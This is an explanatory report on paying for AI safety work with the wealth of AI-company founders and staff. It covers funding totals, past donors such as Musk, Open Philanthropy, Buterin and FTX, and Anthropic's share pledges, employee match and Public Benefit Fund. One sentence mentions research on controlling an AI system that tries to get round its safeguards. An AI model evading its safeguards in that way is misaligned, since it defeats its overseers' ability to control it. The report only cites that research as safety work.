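# Paying for AI safety and defence with the wealth and talent of AI companies

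## The proposal and the terms needed to follow it

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their growth has made founders, employees and early investors very rich, mostly in shares. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in San Francisco in 2021. It listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and owns about a quarter of it. Many of the people who hold this wealth also think AI could do great harm. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and whose members have long counted AI among the gravest risks.

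The proposal is that some of the money and skilled people AI companies have produced should move into guarding against AI's dangers. The companies have produced more of both than their owners and staff need, and the work is small by comparison. The money would come from surplus wealth, which is money its holders don't need for themselves or have to put back into the business. The work is AI safety work, which covers research, evaluation, policy and institution building that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. A defensive project is any work that makes AI systems safer or makes society harder to harm with them. Examples include alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), cyber defence and protection against pandemics.

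The idea has no single author. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe gave the general version, which covers giving to all causes, its best-known name: a "third wave" of American philanthropy after the industrial fortunes of the nineteenth century and the internet fortunes of recent decades, as The New Indian Express reported. The narrower claim, that a good part of the money should go to safety and defence, needs a separate argument, which usually starts with how little money the field has.

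### The size of the field

Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, keeps a running table of who gives what in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The rows in the 1 November version add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

The jump is partly a result of how the table counts money. More than half of the 2026 sum is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, is allocating to catastrophic risks of every kind, whereas its 2025 entry of $409 million covers only grants from two funds. Another $250 million is Manifund's guess at what the OpenAI Foundation will give, and the Foundation had not yet published a list of those grants. The table also counts some money twice, when a large funder gives it to a smaller one that then passes it on. However, it omits what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and nearly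 all government money. Donors probably gave somewhat over half a billion dollars in 2025 and will give more than a billion in 2026, but the data don't support more exact figures.

Even the generous figure for 2026 is about an eighth of one percent of Anthropic's value at listing. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets one year's spending against a stock of wealth, but the gap is still large when the field's whole recorded history is counted. By the start of November 2026, Trace, Manifund's database of grants, held $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, with dated grants going back to 2007. *Announcing Trace* explains that the database includes rough estimates where funders publish nothing. Nearly two decades of recorded giving amount to less than a quarter of one percent of Anthropic's market value. OpenAI adds to the imbalance. At its restructuring in 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's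 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies $500 billion for the whole company, and by spring 2026 investors were paying prices that implied about $850 billion.

AI safety is also short of people. The most recent full count, from September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time workers at just over 110 organisations, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same researcher estimated 400 for 2022. Readers pointed out that the 2025 count missed many Chinese groups and academics who do safety research without calling it that. It also listed 10 technical staff at one Berkeley centre where a member counted about 18. The count may be too high for policy organisations, because the researcher had to guess what share of their staff worked on AI safety. A member of one Cambridge institute with a broad remit, listed at 25 people, thought perhaps a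 quarter of its work was relevant. The true total could be 50% higher. Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

Whether a small field is underfunded depends on how much should be spent on it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts from the value that American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. Removing a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head. Spread over the two decades in which the danger might arrive, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) summarised his fuller modelling, which puts the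 best level of spending at no less than 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and above 20% in some scenarios.

The lower of those figures is nearly 170 times what Manifund expects donors to give in 2026. But the $100,000 is what removing the whole risk would be worth. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth as much, and one that removes none is worth nothing, however large the danger. So the argument strongly supports the view that a rich society should be willing to spend far more, but it is a much weaker guide to what the next million dollars would achieve in the field today. It also concerns society's whole budget, and private giving could supply only part of that.

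### What counts as defensive work

All these totals depend on how the field is defined. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff define it as the people and organisations that seek to reduce extreme AI risks through and with private philanthropy. They separate it from AI ethics, a larger movement concerned with bias, transparency, and who holds power over automated decisions. They acknowledge that this separation is rough, since both communities worry about manipulation, privacy and independent auditing, and many people work in both.

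Funders differ in what they count as AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biological and cyber defence and the safety of models, but also AI's effects on young people, which many in the safety field would put in a different category. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds safety research alongside a larger portfolio that includes speeding up AI capabilities. Headline figures such as "a billion dollars for AI safety" therefore can't be compared without checking which grants they include.

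The harder dispute is about safety research that also makes products better. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they rated highly. Safety researchers developed much of the method to teach machines goals that are difficult to write down, and it later made chatbots useful enough to sell. A model that reliably does what its user asks is safer in one sense, but it is also more profitable, and the extra profit pays for the next, more powerful model. Cyber defence has a similar problem, because a system that finds software flaws for owners to repair will also find them for attackers.

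One reasonable test is whether a company would have paid for the work anyway. If so, a donor's money mostly replaces the company's and adds little. The test isn't decisive, because a company may do the work late or keep the results to itself, in which case an outside group that repeats the work in public adds something real. Campos and Schiff describe a deeper disagreement. Some people in the field hold that helping a leading company build highly capable AI is itself a contribution to safety. Others think it makes the danger worse, so they wouldn't count much of what the first group would fund as safety work at all.

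### From an employee's shares to a grant

Most of the new wealth is equity (ownership in the form of shares), but a research group needs cash to pay salaries. The steps from shares to cash are easiest to follow through the example of a fictional engineer.

Her employer grants her 10,000 shares, which become hers in instalments over four years. The company is private, so its shares have no market price. When investors next put money in, they pay $100 a share, and the company's valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares. Her grant is now worth $1 million on paper, but nobody has offered to buy any of her shares.

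A year later the company arranges a tender offer, in which staff may sell a limited number of shares to the company or to outside investors. She sells the most she is allowed to, a fifth of her holding, for $200,000 before tax. Anthropic set similar limits in its 2025 buyback, when staff who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

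The company lists on the stock market at $500 a share. Her remaining 8,000 shares are worth $4 million, but a lock-up bars insiders from selling for a period after the listing. By the time it ends, the price has fallen to $400. She gives 2,000 shares, worth $800,000, to a charitable account, which sells them. Because the account belongs to a charity, nobody pays tax on the gain and the full $800,000 is available for grants. If she had sold the shares herself, she would have owed that tax and could have donated only what was left. She also deducts the gift from her taxable income that year, within limits. Some months later she recommends a $100,000 grant to a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the group hires someone.

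On the day of the listing, a newspaper estimating the fortunes of AI staff would have listed hers as $4 million. Although nothing went wrong, the research group has received only $100,000 of that. Most of the rest is money she kept, or gave to the account and has not yet granted.

### Who controls the money

The engineer's charitable account is a donor-advised fund. Larger donors often prefer a private foundation, and a company can keep the money in its own subsidiary. The table also includes the public benefit corporation because OpenAI's business and Anthropic both have this legal form, and people sometimes mistake the label for a promise to give money away.

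| Form | Who controls the money | What it must pay out | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised fund | A sponsoring charity owns it; the donor recommends grants, and the sponsor usually agrees | Nothing | The sponsor's combined accounts and grants, without the donor behind each grant |
| Private foundation | A board, which the donor usually picks | About 5% of assets a year | A yearly tax return that lists its grants |
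| Company-owned limited liability company | The parent company | Nothing | No charity tax return; reports on its giving are voluntary |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors, who must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit | Nothing | In Delaware, a report to shareholders at least every two years |

The donor-advised fund is the simplest option to open and the easiest to leave idle. The gift is irrevocable and the tax deduction is immediate, so the donor has no financial reason to hurry to grant the money to charities. The sponsor has none either, a commentary in Fortune (2026) argued, because sponsors typically collect fees on the assets they hold. The investment firm Fidelity has earned more than $1 billion in five years from running its charitable arm. A private foundation can also delay, but it must pay out at least 5% of its assets each year, and outsiders can see where the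 money went.

Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a fund, which it chose to structure as a wholly owned limited liability company. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that with this structure "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary." That may suit a fund that needs to act fast or invest in businesses as well as charities, but outsiders must depend on what Anthropic decides to tell them.

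### What has to be true

The proposal rests on five claims, though it sounds almost self-evident when put in two sentences. All five have to be true at once, because generous donors achieve little in a field with nobody to hire, and a large workforce is no use if it can't speak freely.

- The wealth can become cash. Many Anthropic employees can neither sell nor give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the Associated Press found sceptics who doubt, given how volatile the sector is, that the sums people now quote will still be there.

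- The donors will give, reasonably soon, and to this. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, which is a striking promise. The record is less encouraging. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* noted that in the two earlier waves of American wealth the rich gave away about 1 to 1.5% a year, where the hopeful estimates for AI money assume something like 10%. The historian Benjamin Soskis expects AI donors to feel more urgency than their predecessors did, yet he also counts few technology executives who ever "actually managed to empty the safe." And whatever they do give may go to global health or animal welfare, which have strong claims of their own.

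- Good projects exist, and someone can tell them from the bad ones. There is some evidence for this at the small end. When a new funding scheme, grantmaking.ai, offered $1 million in 2026, it drew 581 applications; reviewers endorsed 91 and the money stretched to 33. Whether the same holds for grants of $50 million is a different matter.

- Skilled people will move. A boom that pays for safety jobs also raises the pay of everyone who stays put, and an engineer who leaves early forfeits the shares she hasn't yet earned. Then again, someone who has already made a fortune can afford a pay cut. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field, had made 95 career transition grants by November 2026, for about $5.7 million in all.

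- The work stays independent of the companies whose shares paid for it. A donor with most of her wealth in Anthropic stock loses money if regulators slow Anthropic down, and the groups she funds know that. The Astralis Foundation, a European funder, avoids the problem by refusing money from the major AI companies and their employees. If every funder did the same, there would be no proposal left to discuss.

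## Earlier technology fortunes that paid for AI safety research

AI safety research has depended on technology fortunes since it began. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, was among the first groups to ask whether AI could wipe out humanity. It relied on gifts from a few private donors, led by Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Campos and Schiff recount that MIRI's founder introduced Thiel to the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and that Thiel became their first investor.

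Larger gifts came later, and four of them worked quite differently. Elon Musk paid for an open competition. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna built a permanent staff of grantmakers to investigate projects and decide which to fund. Vitalik Buterin donated a large amount of crypto tokens without conditions, and Sam Bankman-Fried set out to give away hundreds of millions of dollars within a year.

### Musk and the first open grant round

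In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young Boston nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Afterwards Musk, who had made his money from PayPal, Tesla and SpaceX, announced a gift of $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 applicants responded to FLI's call for proposals. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 winning teams would share about $7 million, including $1.5 million for a policy research centre run from Oxford and Cambridge. FLI kept back $4 million for whichever areas looked most promising later. FLI's later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a total of $6.5 million for the round.

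Musk capped the round at $6 million and released it at $2 million a year for three years. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding, so shorter projects left money unused in the later years. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation that Moskovitz and Tuna funded, added $1,186,000, which got round this problem and paid for proposals that would otherwise have missed out. Its write-up, GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), also reports that some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew after FLI told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. These withdrawals may partly explain why few of the winning projects dealt with deep learning, the technique behind all of today's leading AI systems.

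Two years later, the results looked decent but modest. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reported FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. It identified four projects as especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more that seemed worth funding and unlikely to have happened otherwise. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. The reviewers had also become more worried that academics would describe their existing research as AI safety to get funding. They had not studied the projects in depth, and one of them had helped FLI run the round, so these are only informed impressions.

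Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, was on the selection panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants.

### Moskovitz, Tuna and a permanent staff

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook. In 2011 he and his wife, Tuna, set up a foundation called Good Ventures to give the fortune away, and Open Philanthropy developed as the organisation that advised them on how to do it. It named AI risk a priority in March 2015, a few months before it added money to Musk's round. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* says the new name was meant to separate the organisation from Good Ventures, because it now wanted to direct other donors' money too.

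Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety took a long time to become large. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. It took nine years to go from a grant of about $1 million to the 2024 total, which is expected to grow about sixfold by 2026.

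Most of the 2026 money still comes from one couple. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient expected about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures alone. Transformer puts Moskovitz's wealth at roughly $10 billion, so he and Tuna would be giving about a tenth of their fortune to a single cause in one year. The true share is probably lower, since the foundation already holds assets that may not count as his, but it is still far above what rich Americans gave in earlier booms. Moskovitz and Tuna reached this level with an experienced staff, some fifteen years after they set up the foundation. Someone who sells her first shares in 2027 will not have had that time or have such a staff.

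Coefficient's own list of successes includes Cybench, a test of AI systems' hacking ability that government institutes now use, and early support for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep an AI system under control even if it tries to get round its safeguards. Coefficient also funded MATS, a training programme that reports that 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety and security. These examples come from a post meant to attract donors, so it left out the grants that failed. They do show that long-term funding can support a group from its start until governments use its work.

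### Buterin's tokens

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, held enormous quantities of Shiba Inu, a token that had started as a joke and then shot up in price. In May 2021 he gave more than 50 trillion of them, along with other tokens of the same sort, to a Covid relief fund in India. The donation was worth an estimated $1.2 billion, according to *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021).

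FLI received a gift of the same kind that year. The usual figure for it is $665.8 million, which appears in *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks advocacy groups. FLI's own account, *Finances*, calls the gift "large and unconditional" but gives no dollar value. The $665.8 million is best read as a value on paper. The cash FLI raised depended on when it sold and how far its own selling pushed the price down, and could have been very different from that figure.

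Even so, the gift gave FLI an endowment that covered nearly all of its spending in 2024. The institute spent $17 million that year, about half of it on grants to other organisations, and took in only $85,000 from new and individual donors. FLI says that Buterin has no role in its decisions. It also refuses money from big technology companies and from anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), which few organisations in the field could afford to do.

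The funding has since become harder for outsiders to trace. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *Financial Statements* for 2025 record spending of $46.2 million and year-end net assets of $4.3 million. One donor supplied 99% of the income. The accounts list $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, a separate nonprofit with FLI's executive director on its board, but don't show where that foundation got its money. FLI no longer has to please outside donors, but it relies on a yearly transfer from an allied organisation.

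### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was the main donor to its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation. The foundation opened its Future Fund at the end of February 2022. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported that the fund might give up to $1 billion that year and wanted projects that could grow to usefully spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

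The fund's staff used 2022 to experiment with ways to give money away quickly. They had the most hope for regranting, which means giving many individuals their own budgets to make grants. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund’s regranting program* introduced the first 21 regrantors, mostly with budgets between $250,000 and a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. By early April there were more than 100 regrantors, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for the trial.

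Regrantors recommended promising people or projects to the fund. Staff checked each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the community, and otherwise approved it by default. They usually replied within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and suggested paying him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within a day, in time for him to turn down a law firm. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how well they chose, and topped up the budgets of the most active ones.

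By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, broke them down by how the fund had found them:

| Channel | Who picked the projects | Grants and investments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | Over 100 outsiders, with a staff check | 168 | about $31 million |
| Open call | Staff, from over 1,700 applications | 69 | about $26 million |
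| Staff-led grants | Staff | 25 | about $73 million |

The fund made 76 of its grants for AI, but these totalled only $20 million, less than it gave to biological risk or to effective altruism. The rest went to causes including economic growth and forecasting.

The team liked regranting best. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and most of the grants went to people the staff wouldn't otherwise have heard of. This verdict calls for some caution, because the staff were judging their own programme after about four months, before most grantees had produced anything and when more than half of the regrantors hadn't made a grant. The fund also said it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, on its own judgement. So the regrantors widened the search a good deal but didn't much change the kinds of grants that were made. More than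 half of all the money still went to the 25 grants that staff had found themselves.

In early November 2022, news emerged that Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to cover risky bets by his own hedge fund, and FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund's whole team had quit in an open letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor," but they gave no total. In March 2024, a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for stealing from customers (Claims Journal, *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK*, 2024).

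Grantees who had already received their money then found that they might have to return it. The law lets the people winding up a bankrupt company recover some of the payments it made before the bankruptcy and share them among its creditors, which is known as a clawback. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects, paid back $26.8 million. ChainCatcher's *A charity has agreed to repay approximately $26.8 million in donations*, relaying a British charity news site, said this was 100% of what the charity's American and British arms had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A commenter on *Habryka’s quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that the American arm had settled because it had no workable defence for that year's transfers. BERI, a small Berkeley charity that supports research on existential risk, also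 returned all its FTX money.

FTX's customers fared better than almost anyone expected. The Block's *Judge approves $12.7 billion settlement between FTX and CFTC* described a plan to pay 98% of creditors at least 118% of their allowed claims, but grantees who had not received their grants got no similar repayment.

### Which parts of the FTX story apply to AI shares

Unlike the money behind FTX's donations, Anthropic staff's shares were acquired lawfully. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a pathogen detection programme at the nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody could claw back donations of legitimately earned equity. He is very likely right, which removes the risk that frightened many charities most in the FTX affair.

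Transformer also pointed out, correctly, that Anthropic has a real product and real revenue. But in the summer of 2022, FTX also looked like a thriving business to the people who took its money. Anthropic's stock market listing is better protection, because a listed company has to publish audited accounts.

Neither difference protects a grantee who is still waiting to be paid. Some of the Future Fund's grantees had to return money they had received, and others never received money they had been promised. Lawful wealth protects grantees only from having to return money. Suppose a donor promises a research group $3 million a year for three years, intends to pay from Anthropic shares, and sees the price drop by 80% after the first payment. The group has to lay off its staff even though nobody has committed a crime. Anthropic has far more donors than FTX did, but that helps less than it seems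 to, because most of them hold the same shares and would lose money at the same time. Many also prefer to keep their shares. Transformer noted that would-be buyers were reportedly struggling in early 2026 to find Anthropic employees who wanted to sell.

Buterin's gift was at least as volatile as anything FTX offered, yet it was still funding FLI years later. He transferred the tokens outright, so FLI could choose when to sell them and no longer depended on his fortune. Grantees would be similarly protected if a donor moved shares into a charitable account and let the account sell them before she promised anyone money.

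AI donors are also in a hurry, as the Future Fund was, but for a more serious reason. The Future Fund wanted to test its methods at scale within a year, whereas many AI donors think the most dangerous systems may be only a few years away. Coefficient has shortened its investigations for the same reason. FTX's fund approved grants in as little as 72 hours, but a slower fund would also have collapsed when the exchange failed. The speed did harm because the fund encouraged people to leave jobs and start organisations by committing money it didn't yet hold. A donor can decide in three days and still do little harm if she pays the whole grant up front.

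The Future Fund relied on a single donor, and five people signed its June report. Anthropic's wealth is spread over thousands of employees, which should improve how funding decisions are made if enough of them choose for themselves what to fund.

### How much of the field one funder pays for

FTX's collapse left AI safety even more dependent on Good Ventures. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 giving in Manifund's table, or 62% using Coefficient's own figure for that year, which covers a somewhat different set of grants. Because the table has flaws, the real share could differ considerably from both numbers, but it was probably more than half.

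In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before it changed its name, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. It says, for example, that it was too slow to act on the view that more capable AI had made technical safety research more productive, and that by late 2025 it was trying to catch up. When one funder supplies most of the money, a mistake like this can hold back a whole line of research, though in this case a smaller, independent body, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of the work in the meantime.

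Other gaps follow from what Good Ventures chooses not to support. The post mentions some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. An earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, gave a longer list. It included many think tanks outside the United States, which don't want to appear under American influence, and most work on agent foundations (the mathematical study of how an ideal decision-maker would reason). Open Philanthropy had judged most agent foundations work below its funding bar. That judgment may well have been correct, but researchers who disagreed had few other places to apply.

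A policy group's influence depends partly on who funds it. A group that works on European law is more persuasive if it has European donors, and a right-of-centre group if it has right-of-centre ones. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees also want less than half of their budget to come from any one source. When Good Ventures has reached that limit, each dollar from another donor can allow it to give roughly one more.

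The post concludes that Coefficient can usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures makes. Coefficient advises more than 20 such donors and was looking for more, so it had an interest in the claim. The multiple is still plausible, because the dominant funder has ruled out some of these grants, which is why they look so good. The advantage would shrink as soon as a few other large donors arrived.

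Transformer goes further than Coefficient, describing Coefficient's influence on the field's research agenda as outsized. Its article also discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's own main funder, which suggests how hard it is to find a well-informed observer whom Coefficient doesn't pay. New donors could reduce or increase that influence. In the October post, Coefficient said that it typically advised donors on their independent giving and did not run central pools of money. The November reorganisation created funds that outside donors can pay into, with Coefficient's staff choosing the grants. These funds are by far the easiest option for a busy engineer with a few million dollars to give. If most of Anthropic's donors use them, the field will have thousands of funders but hardly any more people deciding what to fund than it has now.

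## How Anthropic shares become charitable money

Anthropic's shares, which the company sold at $83 each, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Soon afterwards the technology site TechCrunch valued them at about $95, according to UA.News' summary of its reporting, *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Protos calculated in *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* that investors had paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025, $25.91 in February 2026 and $58.90 in May 2026. At $95 a share, a holding worth $1 million in March 2025 had grown to about $17 million.

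Some Anthropic shares should eventually pay for charity or other public causes. The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their own equity. Employees donate shares, and the company adds more of its own to each gift. Anthropic has also committed 5% of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic said in October that these add up to roughly 20% of the company, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. That is unusually large for a company of this size, but the people who control each part have very different obligations.

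### The co-founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, have promised shares worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to the Associated Press report on KSL. This implies that the seven own about $140 billion of stock, or $20 billion each, and that the pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares. Transformer put the same pledge at $37.8 billion when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, so its value has tripled in nine months.

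Each founder decides when to give, to whom and in what form. The pledge has no publicly reported deadline, list of causes or enforcer. The founders risk their reputations if they break it, but a charity still couldn't borrow against it or plan a budget around it.

The founders have sold little so far. Each planned to sell slightly more than 3.3 million shares at the listing, according to TechCrunch figures reported in the Russian site Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. At $83 a share, each would receive about $275 million for roughly 1.4% of their holdings. Both Amodeis had also sold some shares in a tender offer in April, at $25.91 a share, as had Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Open Philanthropy.

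Founders who give away shares usually give away votes too, which is a good reason to delay giving. Anthropic's seven founders avoid this problem because they jointly control a special share, called Class F, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. They decide by majority how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If the lock-up allowed it, they could immediately donate everything they have promised and still control the votes. Keeping control removes one reason to wait, but it doesn't make them any more likely to give.

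### The employee match

Employees choose their own charities. When they donate shares they have already earned, the company donates shares too. It gives three for each share donated by longer-serving staff and one for each share donated by staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024.

Suppose an engineer who joined in 2023 gives 1,000 shares when the price is $95. Her gift is worth $95,000, Anthropic adds 3,000 shares, and her chosen charity receives stock worth $380,000. The same gift from a colleague who joined in 2025 produces only $190,000. The plan matches donated shares, so an employee who sells first and donates the cash presumably gets no match. That is a strong reason to give stock, on top of the tax advantages.

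About half of Anthropic's employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News. They can pledge shares now and hand them over later. Anthropic's promise to add shares of its own is fairly firm. For newer staff, the plan states that "the company will donate one non-voting share for each donated share equivalent," as quoted by Protos. Anthropic also reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its side of pledges employees made before 30 September, according to the S-1 prospectus it filed with the American market regulator in late October. The employees' own promise is weaker. UA.News notes that the final sum depends on whether they carry out their pledges, and the company owes nothing on a gift that an employee never makes.

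Anthropic employees donated shares in August 2026, and in October the company matched their gifts with about 28 million shares, which its board valued at $2 billion. The employees' own gifts must have been worth between about $0.7 billion, if every donor qualified for the higher matching rate, and $2 billion, if none did. Charities or charitable accounts therefore received between about $2.7 billion and $4 billion of stock from the August gifts and the company's match, before Anthropic had listed. Even the lower figure is more than Manifund expects all AI safety donors to give in 2026, although the employees could choose any cause.

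Anthropic pays for the match in new shares, so it needs no cash but must record the cost as an expense. It recorded $2 billion in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion. At $95 a share, matching the remaining pledges would cost about $52 billion, well above the company's $35 billion of revenue in the twelve months to September. Other shareholders bear this cost because the new shares slightly reduce the part of the company that each of them owns. Investors who bought at the listing did so with the reserve disclosed, so they have little reason to complain about it, but they might object to a similarly generous match in future years.

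Pledging also gives employees some power over the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, describes Class E shares, which give employees votes on certain unusual matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Together with the founders, these employees can overrule the independent trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. Employees who care about how the company develops AI therefore have a reason to pledge besides charity.

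Many employees can't give much more until the lock-up ends in spring 2027. Even then, outsiders will learn more about how much is given than about who receives it. Anthropic reports what the match costs, but some of the shares will go into donor-advised funds, which don't reveal the donor behind each grant. Anthropic works with several providers of these funds, including Daffy, whose chief executive, Adam Nash, told the Associated Press that people who work in AI "are giving now." He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the August donations suggest he is at least partly right.

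### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026 in a post called "Investing in the public benefit". The fund's 5% is about 850 million shares, consistent with the company's total of 16.9 billion before the listing. The stock is non-voting Class N, which converts to ordinary voting shares only when it is sold. The fund therefore won't have a say in how Anthropic is run, and the company can't use it as a friendly voting bloc.

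Moving shares into the fund doesn't give anything away, because Anthropic wholly owns it. The money leaves the company's control only when the fund makes a grant or pays someone, and no law requires it to do either in any given year. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reported in October that stockholders still had to approve the plan and that Anthropic had not decided how to govern the fund. The fund had received its shares by the time TechCrunch published its estimate, after the listing.

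For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund, but it can refuse, so this growth is not guaranteed. Measured from the listing price, the next step comes at $124.50 a share. An extra 2% would then be about 340 million shares, worth some $42 billion, while the company would have gained roughly $700 billion in value since listing. Shareholders would be giving up about 6% of their gain, which seems a modest price for a company that expects AI to transform the economy.

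The board's membership therefore matters. The independent trust elects a majority of the directors, and the founders largely decide who fills the other seats through their special share, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health. None of these people has to answer to a charity regulator for the fund's choices.

Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political donations, in the United States or abroad. Many other uses remain open, and the company has mentioned large gifts to nonprofits, help for workers displaced by AI and direct payments to "specific populations". It has also promised to publish details of the fund's structure in the coming months, along with a report on how well it is serving its public mission.

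That mission may not bind the company tightly. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts told the Associated Press that the filing gives Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure the public good. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly." For the fund, that test could come after a bad year, when the board has to choose between giving away billions of dollars of stock and keeping it in reserve. An independent foundation would already own the shares and could continue giving.

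### Rebuilding the $156 billion estimate

TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' gifts and the company's match could send about $156 billion to charity. Readers can reproduce the estimate from three share counts and a share price.

The figures for the fund (850 million shares) and the matching reserve (about 550 million) come from the company's disclosures. The number of shares that employees have pledged is harder to find, because each reserved share can match either one pledged share or a third of one. TechCrunch valued the pledges at about $23 billion, which is about 242 million shares at $95 each. To fit both totals, about 462 million of the reserved shares (84%) must match 154 million pledged shares at three to one, and the other 88 million must match 88 million pledged shares at one to one.

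The three groups add up to 1,642 million shares, so each $1 increase in the share price adds about $1.6 billion to the total. The table uses prices that investors have paid or that matter to the fund. It lists the founders' pledge in a separate column because TechCrunch's figure leaves it out.

| Share price | When it applied | Fund | Company match | Employee pledges | Total | Founders' pledge, not in the total |
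|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25.91 | February 2026 funding round | $22bn | $14bn | $6bn | $43bn | $35bn |
| $58.90 | May 2026 funding round | $50bn | $32bn | $14bn | $97bn | $79bn |
| $83 | Listing in November 2026 | $71bn | $46bn | $20bn | $136bn | $112bn |
| $95 | TechCrunch's estimate | $81bn | $52bn | $23bn | $156bn | $128bn |
| $124.50 | Next step for the fund, before any extra shares | $106bn | $68bn | $30bn | $204bn | $168bn |

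(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

If Anthropic's share price fell back to its February 2026 level, the total would shrink by nearly three quarters. That was the price only nine months before the company listed, and nobody considered it a crash at the time.

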